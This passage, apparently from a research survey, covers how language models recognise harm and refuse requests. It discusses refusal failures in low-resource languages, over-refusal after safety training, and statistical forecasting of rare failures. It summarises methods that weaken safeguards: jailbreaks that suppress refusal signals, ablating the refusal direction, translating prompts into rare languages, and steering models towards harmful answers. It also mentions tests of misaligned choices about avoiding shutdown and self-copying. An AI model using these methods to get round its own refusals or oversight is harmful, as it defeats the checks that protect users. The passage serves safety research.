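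Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round refusals, lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Retraining a model to accept harmful requests also left its harmfulness signal largely unchanged. They used the harmfulness signal to build a detector. For Qwen2, it was 75% accurate on persuasively phrased harmful requests, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. However, *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks can suppress both signals before the model begins its reply, so recognition can fail too.

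### Refusal in 23 languages

Translating requests can help test the two explanations without jailbreaks, because refusal rates change a great deal while the request stays roughly the same. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages, which they grouped by share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Ten high-resource languages, such as English and Japanese, each had more than 1%. Seven medium-resource languages, such as Hindi and Korean, each had 0.1 to 1%. The six low-resource languages, each below 0.1%, were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

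The prompts in each language are Google Translate versions of the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless English test prompts. The table gives the share of prompts each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
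| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

Refusal rates varied widely between languages, which the averages don't show. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful prompts in Swahili and 54.9% in Burmese. In Amharic, Qwen refused harmful prompts no more often than harmless ones (4.4% and 5.4%).

Not every failure to refuse was harmful compliance, because the judge, GPT-4o mini, had instructions to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals. A model may produce more of these in a language it handles badly. People who checked 600 of the replies in low-resource languages agreed with the judge 92.5% of the time. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the judge had reported a refusal where the person saw none, so the true refusal rates are probably somewhat lower than reported.

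### Why harm can be decodable but go unrefused

Aziz and colleagues averaged activations over the ten high-resource languages to calculate one harmfulness direction for each model. Ablating this direction at a middle layer cut refusals of harmful prompts in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in Gemma and Llama. Refusal therefore depends on this direction. They then projected prompts in the other languages onto the same direction. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the lowest values were far above chance. Several languages had a high AUC but a low refusal rate, like language A in the invented example.

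Harmful prompts in low-resource languages still tended to score higher than harmless ones, but lower than harmful prompts in high-resource languages. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high even when fewer prompts score high enough for the model to refuse. Adding the harmfulness direction restored many of the missing refusals, and lower-resource languages needed more of it to reach their highest refusal rate, as one would expect if the scores were too low.

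The scores could be lower because harm changes activations somewhat differently in each language. Suppose the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts has length 6 in both English and another language, but the other language's difference points 60 degrees away from the English one. Its projection onto the English direction is then 6 × cos 60° = 3, half the English value. Harmful and harmless prompts in that language may still be easy to tell apart, but a threshold suited to English would be too high.

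Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, measured angles of this kind for 18 languages in three models. They compared small groups of directions that help to identify harm, rather than single directions. The smallest angle between a language's group and the English group was 40 to 65 degrees for high-resource languages and about 85 to 90 degrees for the lowest-resource ones, whose directions would barely project onto the English ones.

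Aziz and colleagues also took their activations at the final token, probably the position where Zhao and colleagues found that requests group by whether the model refuses them rather than by whether they are harmful. The harmfulness direction that Aziz and colleagues found may therefore contain part of the refusal signal. If so, some of what looks like recognised harm could be a refusal signal too weak to make the model refuse.

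### What recalibration achieved

If low scores were the main problem, adjusting for them should restore refusals. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier to label prompts harmful or harmless from the model's activations, using ten directions derived from the high-resource languages. They added the harmfulness direction when the classifier labelled a prompt harmful and removed it when the label was harmless. They tried this first with data from high-resource languages alone, then with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the language being tested.

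With the extra examples, the average refusal rate in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful prompts, and from about 10% to 12.7% for harmless ones. The table shows the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones, which is Youden's J in percentage points.

| Model | No intervention | High-resource data only | With 64 examples in the tested language |
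|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Qwen and Gemma improved considerably without any examples in the tested language, which suggests that the models separate harm from harmlessness in partly the same way across languages. Llama got worse until the researchers added those examples. The examples alone can't explain the classifier's success, because a classifier that used the same examples with a random direction did worse for every model.

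However, this replaces the model's refusal decision with the classifier's, which goes further than lowering the model's own threshold. The result shows that the activations contain usable information about harm, but not that the model would refuse correctly by itself if its scores were higher.

The method also left many failures unexplained. Of the harmful prompts that Qwen still didn't refuse, the classifier had labelled 67.8% as harmful, but adding the direction had not made Qwen refuse them. The figure was 50.3% for Llama and 6.3% for Gemma. In Amharic, Qwen failed this way on 52.1% of all harmful prompts.

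Neither explanation fits these cases well, because the harm was decodable and the signal had been strengthened. The amount added was the same for every language, so it may have been too small for some. The path from the harmfulness signal to a refusal may also be weak in those languages, or the replies may have been garbled. Aziz and colleagues don't separate these possibilities.

The pattern was similar on IndoSafety, a set of prompts in Indonesian and three regional languages. The intervention raised Qwen's refusal rate from 6.0% to 68.1%, and the classifier missed only about 6% of the harmful prompts. But on prompts about local sensitivities, such as ethnic and religious tensions, Qwen failed to refuse 39.4% even after the classifier had labelled them harmful. Native speakers wrote or edited the prompts, so these failures can't be blamed on raw machine translation.

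### The case for weaker understanding

The rival explanation is that models understand other languages less well and so separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for this explanation in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, based on tests in 14 languages. They found that refusal directions from different languages were roughly parallel, and that ablating the English one removed refusals in other languages too. They concluded that the languages share a refusal mechanism, and that the weakness is that models don't separate harmful from harmless requests well enough.

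They measured separation with the silhouette score, which Maskey and colleagues also used to study over-refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English and ranged from 0.22 for German to 0.32 for Yoruba, with Thai and Chinese within that range. But Llama answered 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German, even though Yoruba had the higher score. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same reversal. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's score to harmful prompts that form a compact group without being well separated, so the silhouette score is a poor test of their explanation.

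The same activations can also give both a low silhouette score and a high AUC. The silhouette score uses distances in the whole activation space, most of which has nothing to do with harm, while the AUC here uses a single direction chosen because it separates the two kinds of prompt. Both findings could therefore be correct.

Separation and refusal match more closely in a newer experiment. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir to the same test set and ran it on Qwen2.5-14B.

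| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% |

When Ivanova added the English refusal direction, the share of harmful prompts answered fell to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The model may understand Bashkir and Tajik less well, but lower scores could also explain the difference, since Aziz and colleagues found that lower-resource languages needed larger additions.

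Bashkir's own refusal direction was almost at right angles to the English one at layer 30, where Ivanova took the measurements, but the two were more alike at layers 35 to 40. A test at one layer can therefore miss a signal that is stronger at another. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) also reports that safety signals appeared mainly in late layers in three models, though the order varied between models. Ivanova tested only one model, checked the translations through related languages, and was least confident in the Bashkir ones.

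### What counts as recognising harm?

The test prompts could make models look better at recognising harm than they are. Aziz, Wang and Ivanova all drew their harmful prompts from safety tests and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The two sets differ in subject and style as well as harmfulness, so a direction that only distinguished crime from everyday tasks could have a high AUC on these prompts.

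*Minionese* reduces this problem by using 385 matched pairs of prompts. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a letter inciting violence against a group and the harmless one asks for a letter encouraging peace towards it. Ifebi and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations and got AUCs of at least 0.85 for languages in their top three resource tiers, which include Hindi, Turkish and Swahili. For Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell close to chance in the late layers. Harmful and harmless prompts in Guaraní, a language of Paraguay, were barely separated at any layer.

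They conclude that the harm signal is present but too weak to trigger refusal in many lower-resource languages, and that it breaks down in the lowest-resource ones. They classified most failures as mixed, meaning that both the harmfulness and refusal signals were weak. Llama failed to refuse 100% of harmful prompts translated into Yoruba and 97% of those translated into Zulu.

Aziz and colleagues had found that harm could be detected in Yoruba prompts well above chance, which conflicts with this result. The two studies used different layers and methods, but the matched prompts are the stricter test of whether a model recognises harm. A model that can distinguish a Yoruba request about violence from one about cooking may still miss the difference between inciting violence and opposing it. The title's claim that low-resource failures are "action failures" is therefore too broad, though the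 evidence supports it for many languages between English and Yoruba.

### How OLMo-3 acquired its refusals

Studying versions of a model saved throughout training is another way to separate recognition from refusal. Reblitz-Richardson studied OLMo-3-7B, whose developer, Ai2, publishes these versions. One part of the study tracked the "moral subspace", the space spanned by three directions that distinguish morally loaded from neutral text.

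The moral subspace formed early in pretraining. Its cosine similarity to its final pretrained state was 0.869 after 1,000 steps and 0.999 by the end. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated it by about 40 degrees, lowering the similarity to 0.757, and reinforcement learning barely changed it.

The refusal direction, by contrast, formed mostly during post-training. Before the model had learned to refuse, its activations already contained a direction that separated harmful from harmless requests, but the cosine similarity between that direction and the finished refusal direction was only 0.155. Random directions with a similar spread rarely exceeded 0.070, so the earlier direction was a weak precursor. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 late pretraining checkpoints, so pretraining wasn't gradually building the refusal direction.

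The paper contrasts 0.155 with 0.999, but 0.999 describes changes within pretraining. Comparing 0.155 with 0.757 is fairer, because both span the start of post-training, and the gap is still large. Some of the gap may reflect where the measurements were taken, because the refusal direction comes from the token just before the model's reply, which probably had little special meaning before chat training.

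### What the refusal signal depends on

Reblitz-Richardson then tested whether OLMo-3 uses the same moral information when it refuses requests as when it makes moral judgements. The experiment used 42 pairs of similarly worded requests, each with one harmful and one harmless request. In one pair, for example, the harmful request is for help embezzling from an employer, and the harmless one is for help managing the employer's funds honestly.

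The method, called patching, copies part of the model's activations for one request into its processing of the other. Reblitz-Richardson measured how far this moved two internal readings, one for refusal and one for moral judgement. The patch could include everything or only a limited number of moral directions, and the result was

transfer = (movement with the limited patch) / (movement with the full patch).

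If the full patch moves the refusal reading by 10 units and a limited patch moves it by 2.4, the transfer is 0.24.

| Moral directions included | Transfer to judgement | Transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. A patch containing only the harmfulness direction had a transfer to refusal of 0.33, so it affected refusal at least as much as all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow harm signal and not on most of the model's moral information. But about two-thirds of the effect remains unexplained, so other, unidentified information seems to matter more.

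The result is also statistically fragile, because the only interval reported for a difference between judgement and refusal on this test runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The 95% interval for the refusal transfer with 16 directions, 0.13 to 0.41, does lie below the judgement figure of 0.66. The readings are projections of activations rather than actual refusals. OLMo-3 also refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a separate test, so it may be a poor guide to other models.

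In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, transfer was 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgement, so its refusals seem to use moral information about as broadly as its judgements do. Ablating the refusal direction also lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, but changed OLMo-3's by only about two points. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusal depended on more than the single harmfulness direction, but 19 pairs were too few to tell how much more. Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal and harmfulness directions in GPT-OSS-20B were similar, but did no patching test on that model.

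### Which part of safety training fails to generalise?

In many languages, the main problem seems to be that models recognise harm but don't refuse. Models learn to distinguish harmful from harmless text during pretraining, which covers many languages. Post-training then teaches them to refuse when certain activations occur, and these activations may be typical of the languages and phrasings in the safety data. A request that expresses the same harm in another language or phrasing can produce a harmfulness signal that is recognisable but too weak, or in too different a direction, to cause a refusal.

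Safety training transfers across languages to some extent. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that training models against toxic text in English also made them less toxic in other high- and medium-resource languages. How well a model matched English sentences to their translations predicted how well the training transferred. Safety training should therefore reach a language to the extent that the model represents it like the languages in the training data. For Guaraní, and probably for Yoruba and Zulu, better calibration can't restore distinctions the model hardly makes, so the model would first need to learn the language better.

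Over-refusal may involve the same faulty connection between recognising harm and refusing. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the internal representations of over-refused requests resembled those of harmless requests at the end of the request, and those of refused requests only at the end of the input. This suggests that some surface features trigger refusal without the model representing the request as harmful. But a model can also refuse because it has misread the request, as Qwen did in the word-adding experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

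## What does training on requests near the boundary change?

Training a model on requests near its refusal boundary reduces its mistakes on similar requests. The improvement extends less reliably to other kinds of request, and the model often makes the opposite mistake somewhat more often.

Training on boundary requests also tests what the model learned earlier. If it learned the intended rule but misapplied it in places, correcting some boundary cases should also correct cases missing from the training data. If it learned shortcuts, such as refusing requests with violent verbs, training may stop it from refusing harmless requests that contain those verbs, but not ones that contain other alarming words. Training may also teach a new shortcut that makes the model answer harmful requests.

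### Moving the threshold or telling requests apart

Over-refusals can fall because the model answers all requests more readily, or because it gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In this invented example, a model wrongly refused 20 of 100 harmless requests and wrongly answered 20 of 100 harmful ones before retraining. The table shows its mistakes after retraining.

| | Threshold shift | Better discrimination |
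|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused (20 before) | 7 | 10 |
| Harmful requests answered (20 before) | 42 | 10 |

The threshold shift removes 13 over-refusals but adds 22 harmful answers, and d′ stays at about 1.7. Better discrimination halves both kinds of error and raises d′ to 2.6. A tester who counted only over-refusals would prefer the threshold shift.

Both patterns appear in *OPIUM* (2026), which steered Qwen2.5-7B instead of retraining it. Ordinary steering towards refusal cut successful harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut full answers to harmless requests from 56.3% to 38.4%. A method that optimised for both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones cut successful harmful requests to 27.5% and raised full answers to 61.3%. On Llama 3.1 8B, its rate of full answers was only 2 percentage points higher than with ordinary steering.

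In Gupta and Tanwisuth's data, d′ varied far more between models than between system prompts, so improving discrimination probably requires changing the model.

### Why safety training might not carry over

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed an explanation called mismatched generalisation. As *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) summarises it, a model learns its general abilities from vast and varied data, but its safety training uses much less data and overfits to it. The model can then understand a request in an unfamiliar form but fail to refuse it, as often happens in languages that are rare in its training data.

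Later experiments with AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions, give mixed results. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained models to copy either a safe or an unsafe teacher. The models learned both behaviours about equally easily on the training tasks, but safe behaviour carried over less well to new tasks. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), agents that had learned to respect one overall limit also respected separate limits for each account. They used extra permission when they had it, so they hadn't just become more cautious.

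Changing a related trait may not improve refusals. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested whether models that flatter users less also refuse more harmful requests. In their largest model, an altered form of fine-tuning led to 62% less sycophancy than ordinary fine-tuning on the same flattering replies, but only a 2% relative increase in refusals. In their smallest model, refusals fell.

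### The first few tokens

In 2024, Qi and colleagues proposed another account, that standard safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) restates this account, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theorem for why it happens. Roughly, a model already tends to continue whatever answer has begun, so once training has changed the opening, it has little effect on later tokens.

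Models seem to keep recognizing harm even after they have started a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the tokens that normally mark the start of a reply and inserted them partway through harmful answers. The safety signal in the activations at those tokens was stronger the further into the answer they were inserted. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence fits shallow safety training in some models but doesn't show that training changes only style.

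Other training methods affect later parts of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* measured how much less likely safety training made each token of an unsafe answer. Training in a staged order increased the average drop in log probability at tokens 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess each request before deciding whether to answer, and the effect of training then peaked around the decision instead of the opening words.

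Training a model to refuse even after it has begun to comply can also make it refuse harmless requests. In one experiment, Xue and colleagues trained Llama 2 this way, with general harmless data in the mix, and its refusal rate on school maths problems rose from 0.2% to 51%.

How refusals are written in the training data affects the boundary. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained models on 256 safety prompts and 1,024 ordinary ones. They varied only the form of the safety replies. Some replies opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason, while others gave only the reason. The harmless test prompts came from XSTest and a similar test, OKTest. A partial or overly cautious reply to a harmless prompt counted as a failure.

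| Model and training replies | Harmful answered, AdvBench | Harmful answered, MaliciousInstruct | Harmless not fully answered, XSTest | Harmless not fully answered, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal and reason | 2% | 2% | 61% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reason only | 2% | 6% | 29% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B, refusal and reason | 1% | 0% | 51% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B, reason only | 4% | 6% | 25% | 23% |

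Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals make models rely on superficial cues. The evidence is stronger for Llama, whose d′ on AdvBench and XSTest rises from about 1.8 to 2.6. Mistral's rises only from 2.3 to 2.4, so its improvement could be mostly a shift in its refusal threshold. However, on four harder sets of harmful prompts, both models were about as safe after reason-only training as after the standard form.

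The content of the reason also mattered. Llama failed to fully answer 20% of XSTest's safe prompts when the reasons named the harmful act, and 34% when they referred only to "such a request".

### Matched pairs in *Safety for Whom?*

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, kept the topic fixed and varied what the user wanted done, so that a model couldn't pass the test by reacting to the topic alone. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation and targeted persuasion while still answering factual questions about the same events.

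In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in carrying out the country's 2020 refugee policy. The harmful one asks the model to argue that the force enforced the policy maliciously and deserves condemnation for it. Many people would call that argument ordinary political speech. The researchers leave the choice of boundary to whoever deploys the model, and their experiment tests only whether a model can learn the boundary it is given.

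To create the refusal data, the model was instructed to refuse harmful political prompts, and WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals, filtered out the replies that weren't refusals. Training on refusals alone also changed the model's behavior well beyond politics. In one version, refusals of harmful political prompts rose from 9% to 85%, and unsafe replies on three general safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. But refusals of XSTest's safe prompts also rose, from 2% to 74%.

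The researchers then used a language model to turn harmful training prompts into matched pairs. In the main comparison, they added only the 4,986 harmless prompts from these pairs and trained the model to keep responding to them as it had before safety training. For the test, they made 1,539 new pairs from a separate collection of harmful political prompts.

| Test prompts | Refused without pair data | Refused with pair data |
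|---|---|---|
| 1,539 harmless halves | 32.9% | 4.2% |
| 1,539 harmful halves | 91.9% | 87.7% |

The added data removed about 443 over-refusals and caused 64 more failures to refuse. The model became more willing to answer (c rose from about −0.5 to 0.3), but it also got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones (d′ rose from about 1.8 to 2.9). The result was much better than a threshold shift alone, which would have left the model refusing only about 54% of the harmful prompts if it had cut over-refusals to 4.2%.

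The test pairs came from the same generator as the training pairs, though. In the published examples, the harmless prompts are questions about facts and the harmful ones are instructions to argue a case. A model could do well on the test by distinguishing questions from instructions to persuade, which is close to the intended rule but might fail on a harmful request phrased as a question. WildGuard, which filtered the training data, also scored the test.

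Tests from other sources suggest that training on the pairs corrected errors on similar requests but barely changed the error rate on others. At a later stage of training, using a version of the pair data with verified answers cut Qwen's refusals of the harmless halves from 53% to 5%, but its refusals of XSTest's safe prompts stayed at 13.2%. In a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, refusals of the harmless halves fell from 82% to 29%, while XSTest refusals rose from 18.0% to 19.2%. Unsafe replies on the general safety tests fell by 1.5 percentage points or less in both models.

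Other training data did reduce the XSTest errors. One mixture already included general harmless prompts, and replacing other models' answers to those prompts with Qwen's own answers lowered XSTest refusals from 15.2% to 5.2%. Training on nearly 12,000 harmless prompts with dangerous-looking words also lowered refusals. The paper's text reports fewer unsafe replies after this training, but a figure caption reports more. On the whole, each kind of data corrected mistakes on similar prompts, as one would expect if the model had learned several narrow associations instead of one general rule.

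### Training on prompts found by search

Automated search can produce many boundary cases. Wu and colleagues used EVOREFUSE, their evolutionary search, to build a training set of 3,000 harmless prompts with answers from GPT-4o. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on this set together with the TRIDENT-Core safety data. The table shows the share of prompts the model refused. HarmBench and JailbreakV contain harmful requests, and the other three tests contain harmless ones.

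| Training data | HarmBench | JailbreakV | XSTest | SGTest | EVOREFUSE test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 95% | 60% | 10% | 15% | 66% |
| TRIDENT-Core only | 100% | 81% | 55% | 54% | 98% |
| TRIDENT-Core and OR-Bench | 98% | 70% | 10% | 17% | 44% |
| TRIDENT-Core and EVOREFUSE | 96% | 74% | 7% | 9% | 25% |

A model trained on TRIDENT-Core plus the EVOREFUSE prompts complied with more harmful requests than one trained on TRIDENT-Core alone, by 4 percentage points on HarmBench and 7 on JailbreakV. But it complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones than the original Llama. On JailbreakV and XSTest, d′ (a measure of how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests) rose from about 1.5 for the original to 2.1, so the training did more than shift the threshold for refusing.

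Compared with the original model, refusals fell most on EVOREFUSE's own test, by 41 points, but that test came from the same search method, instruction source and target model as the training data. Refusals fell by only 3 points on XSTest and 6 on SGTest, although they had less room to fall there. XSTest isn't fully independent either, since Wu and colleagues designed their rewriting strategies partly by studying its prompts. SGTest, which contains prompts about Singapore, is probably the fairest test.

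Pan and colleagues used prompts selected by RASS, which ranks them by the model's activations, for direct preference optimisation. This method trains a model to prefer one response over another. The gains were small:

| Model | MORBench, before | MORBench, after | OR-Bench hard set, before | OR-Bench hard set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 32.6% | 31.8% | 76.5% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 25.4% | 23.9% | 52.3% | 49.5% |

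MORBench comes from the same generator as the training prompts, while OR-Bench is a separate test. Training on random prompts from the same pool gave about half as much improvement as training on the prompts RASS selected, so the selection seems to have helped. But these results cover only harmless prompts, and a slight shift in the model's threshold for refusing could explain them.

### Corrections that carry over to other tests

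Two methods from 2026 reduced over-refusal on prompts from other sources, and their evaluations also measured harmful compliance. Xue and colleagues trained their rarely refusing version of Llama 3 to refuse harmful prompts and to answer 248 harmless rewrites of those prompts by GPT-4o. The table compares this with training on general harmless prompts instead of the rewrites. Koala contains ordinary requests, and SORRY-Bench contains harmful ones.

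| Harmless training data | Koala refused | Maths problems refused | OR-Bench hard set refused | SORRY-Bench answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 general prompts | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched prompts | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The small matched set prevented far more over-refusals than the general one, but harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench was 6.6 points higher. The results depended on how closely the prompts matched. With looser rewrites of the same 248 prompts, the model refused 55 to 60% of the Koala requests and answered about 4% of the SORRY-Bench ones.

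*Discern Truth from Falsehood* suggests why matching matters. Training a model to refuse prompt x also changes its chance of refusing another prompt x′, roughly in proportion to their similarity K(x′, x), which measures how much an update on one prompt affects the other. If K is 1 for x itself and 0.8 for a harmless lookalike, a training step that raises the refusal probability of x by 5 percentage points raises the lookalike's by about 4. In the models the paper measured, K between harmful prompts and their lookalikes was high and barely changed during ordinary safety training.

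Before safety training, the paper therefore adds a stage that pushes the activations of the two kinds of prompt apart. It compares this with adding the same lookalikes (250 safe prompts from XSTest) to the safety training data.

| Model | Training | OR-Bench hard set refused | PHTest refused | Unsafe replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety training only | 66% | 20% | 5% |
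| Qwen2.5-7B | Lookalikes added | 47% | 17% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Separated first | 29% | 9% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Safety training only | 41% | 15% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Lookalikes added | 41% | 15% | 9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Separated first | 15% | 10% | 9% |

Adding the lookalikes helped Qwen somewhat but didn't help Llama. Separating the two kinds first reduced over-refusal in both models on prompts from other generators, and increased unsafe replies by at most 2 points. This is the best evidence here that training on boundary cases can teach a distinction that applies beyond the training prompts.

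The improvements on OR-Bench may be overstated because some prompts in its hard set are arguably harmful, and answering them counts as a success. The improvement on PHTest, a useful second check, was smaller. The extra stage also reduced Llama's general ability somewhat. Its accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, fell from 45% to 39%.

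## Can a small test set forecast rare failures?

A small test set can forecast some rare failures if requests like those in it already come close to causing them, but it can't forecast failures caused by a kind of request it doesn't contain.

A typical test has hundreds or thousands of requests, while ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would happen about 2,500 times a day, but a test of 1,000 messages would miss it 99.9% of the time. Even if a model passes all 1,000 randomly chosen requests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 failures per million requests.

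Sometimes the test does contain requests that will fail, but the tester doesn't try them often enough. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most probable token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For OLMo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

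Counts like these depend on a very accurate judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one response in 10,000, those errors alone would produce an apparent failure for 63% of the requests. OLMo's 17.9% suggests that the judge's rate of false flags was lower than one in 10,000, at least on OLMo's responses.

### From elicitation probabilities to a forecast

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that the test itself may not show. They define a request's elicitation probability, written e(x) here, as the probability that a response to request x shows a given behaviour. If the behaviour is refusal, this is the familiar p(x). The method has five steps:

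1. Draw m test requests at random from the same source as the deployment requests.
2. Measure e(x) for each one.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln e(x)), and rank the scores. With 1,000 requests, the highest score estimates the level that about one request in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth-highest the level that about one in 100 reaches.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of requests that score above ψ.
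5. For a deployment of n requests, set S to 1/n, solve for ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert ψ back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums such as record floods. The highest values approach such a line for many distributions, though not all. Where they do, each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides the logarithm of the highest e(x) by the same factor, which is 2 in this invented example that starts from a test of 1,000 requests.

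| How rare the request is | Elicitation probability (invented) | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00000001 (10⁻⁸) | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 (10⁻⁴) | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 (10⁻²) | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 (10⁻¹) | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.32 (10⁻⁰·⁵) | Forecast |

If the tester had sampled one response per request, the test would almost certainly have shown no failures. Yet the forecast is that the worst of a million requests will produce a failure about a third of the time.

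Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from the line. The worst-query risk is the highest e(x) among the n requests. The behaviour frequency is the share of requests with e(x) above some threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each request gets one response:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − e(x₁)) × (1 − e(x₂)) × … × (1 − e(xₙ)).

For example, a million requests that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure give an aggregate risk of 63%.

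### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main tests used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote up to 100,000 prompts for each question, and Jones and colleagues used small samples of these to forecast results for much larger samples. Their method fits a line to the top ten scores, and they compared it with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

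| Quantity | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line did better on all three, but its mean error for worst-query risk was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Of those forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, which matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

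Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would write one exact sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to measure but differs from the probability of a harmful answer. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 Claude 3.5 Haiku responses to each prompt and counted those that contained a keyword from the dangerous instructions. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for simply using the highest probability seen in the test. When no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but a deployment prompt did, the forecast was above 0.5 in 75% of cases.

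The method also worked on behaviour unrelated to dangerous information. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, with up to 100,000 different system prompts. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.06 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve.

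In all these experiments, a model wrote the prompts, and the test and deployment sets came from the same generator. The deployment sets were at most about a thousand times larger than the test sets, but a billion requests is a million times larger than a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but they didn't check, because that would take millions or billions of requests.

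### Measuring small probabilities cheaply

Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by ordinary sampling takes tens of thousands of responses. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, which means sampling from a different distribution and correcting for the difference. They steer the model along its refusal direction so that it gives more harmful answers, then weight each answer y by

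w(y) = (probability that the original model writes y) / (probability that the steered model writes y).

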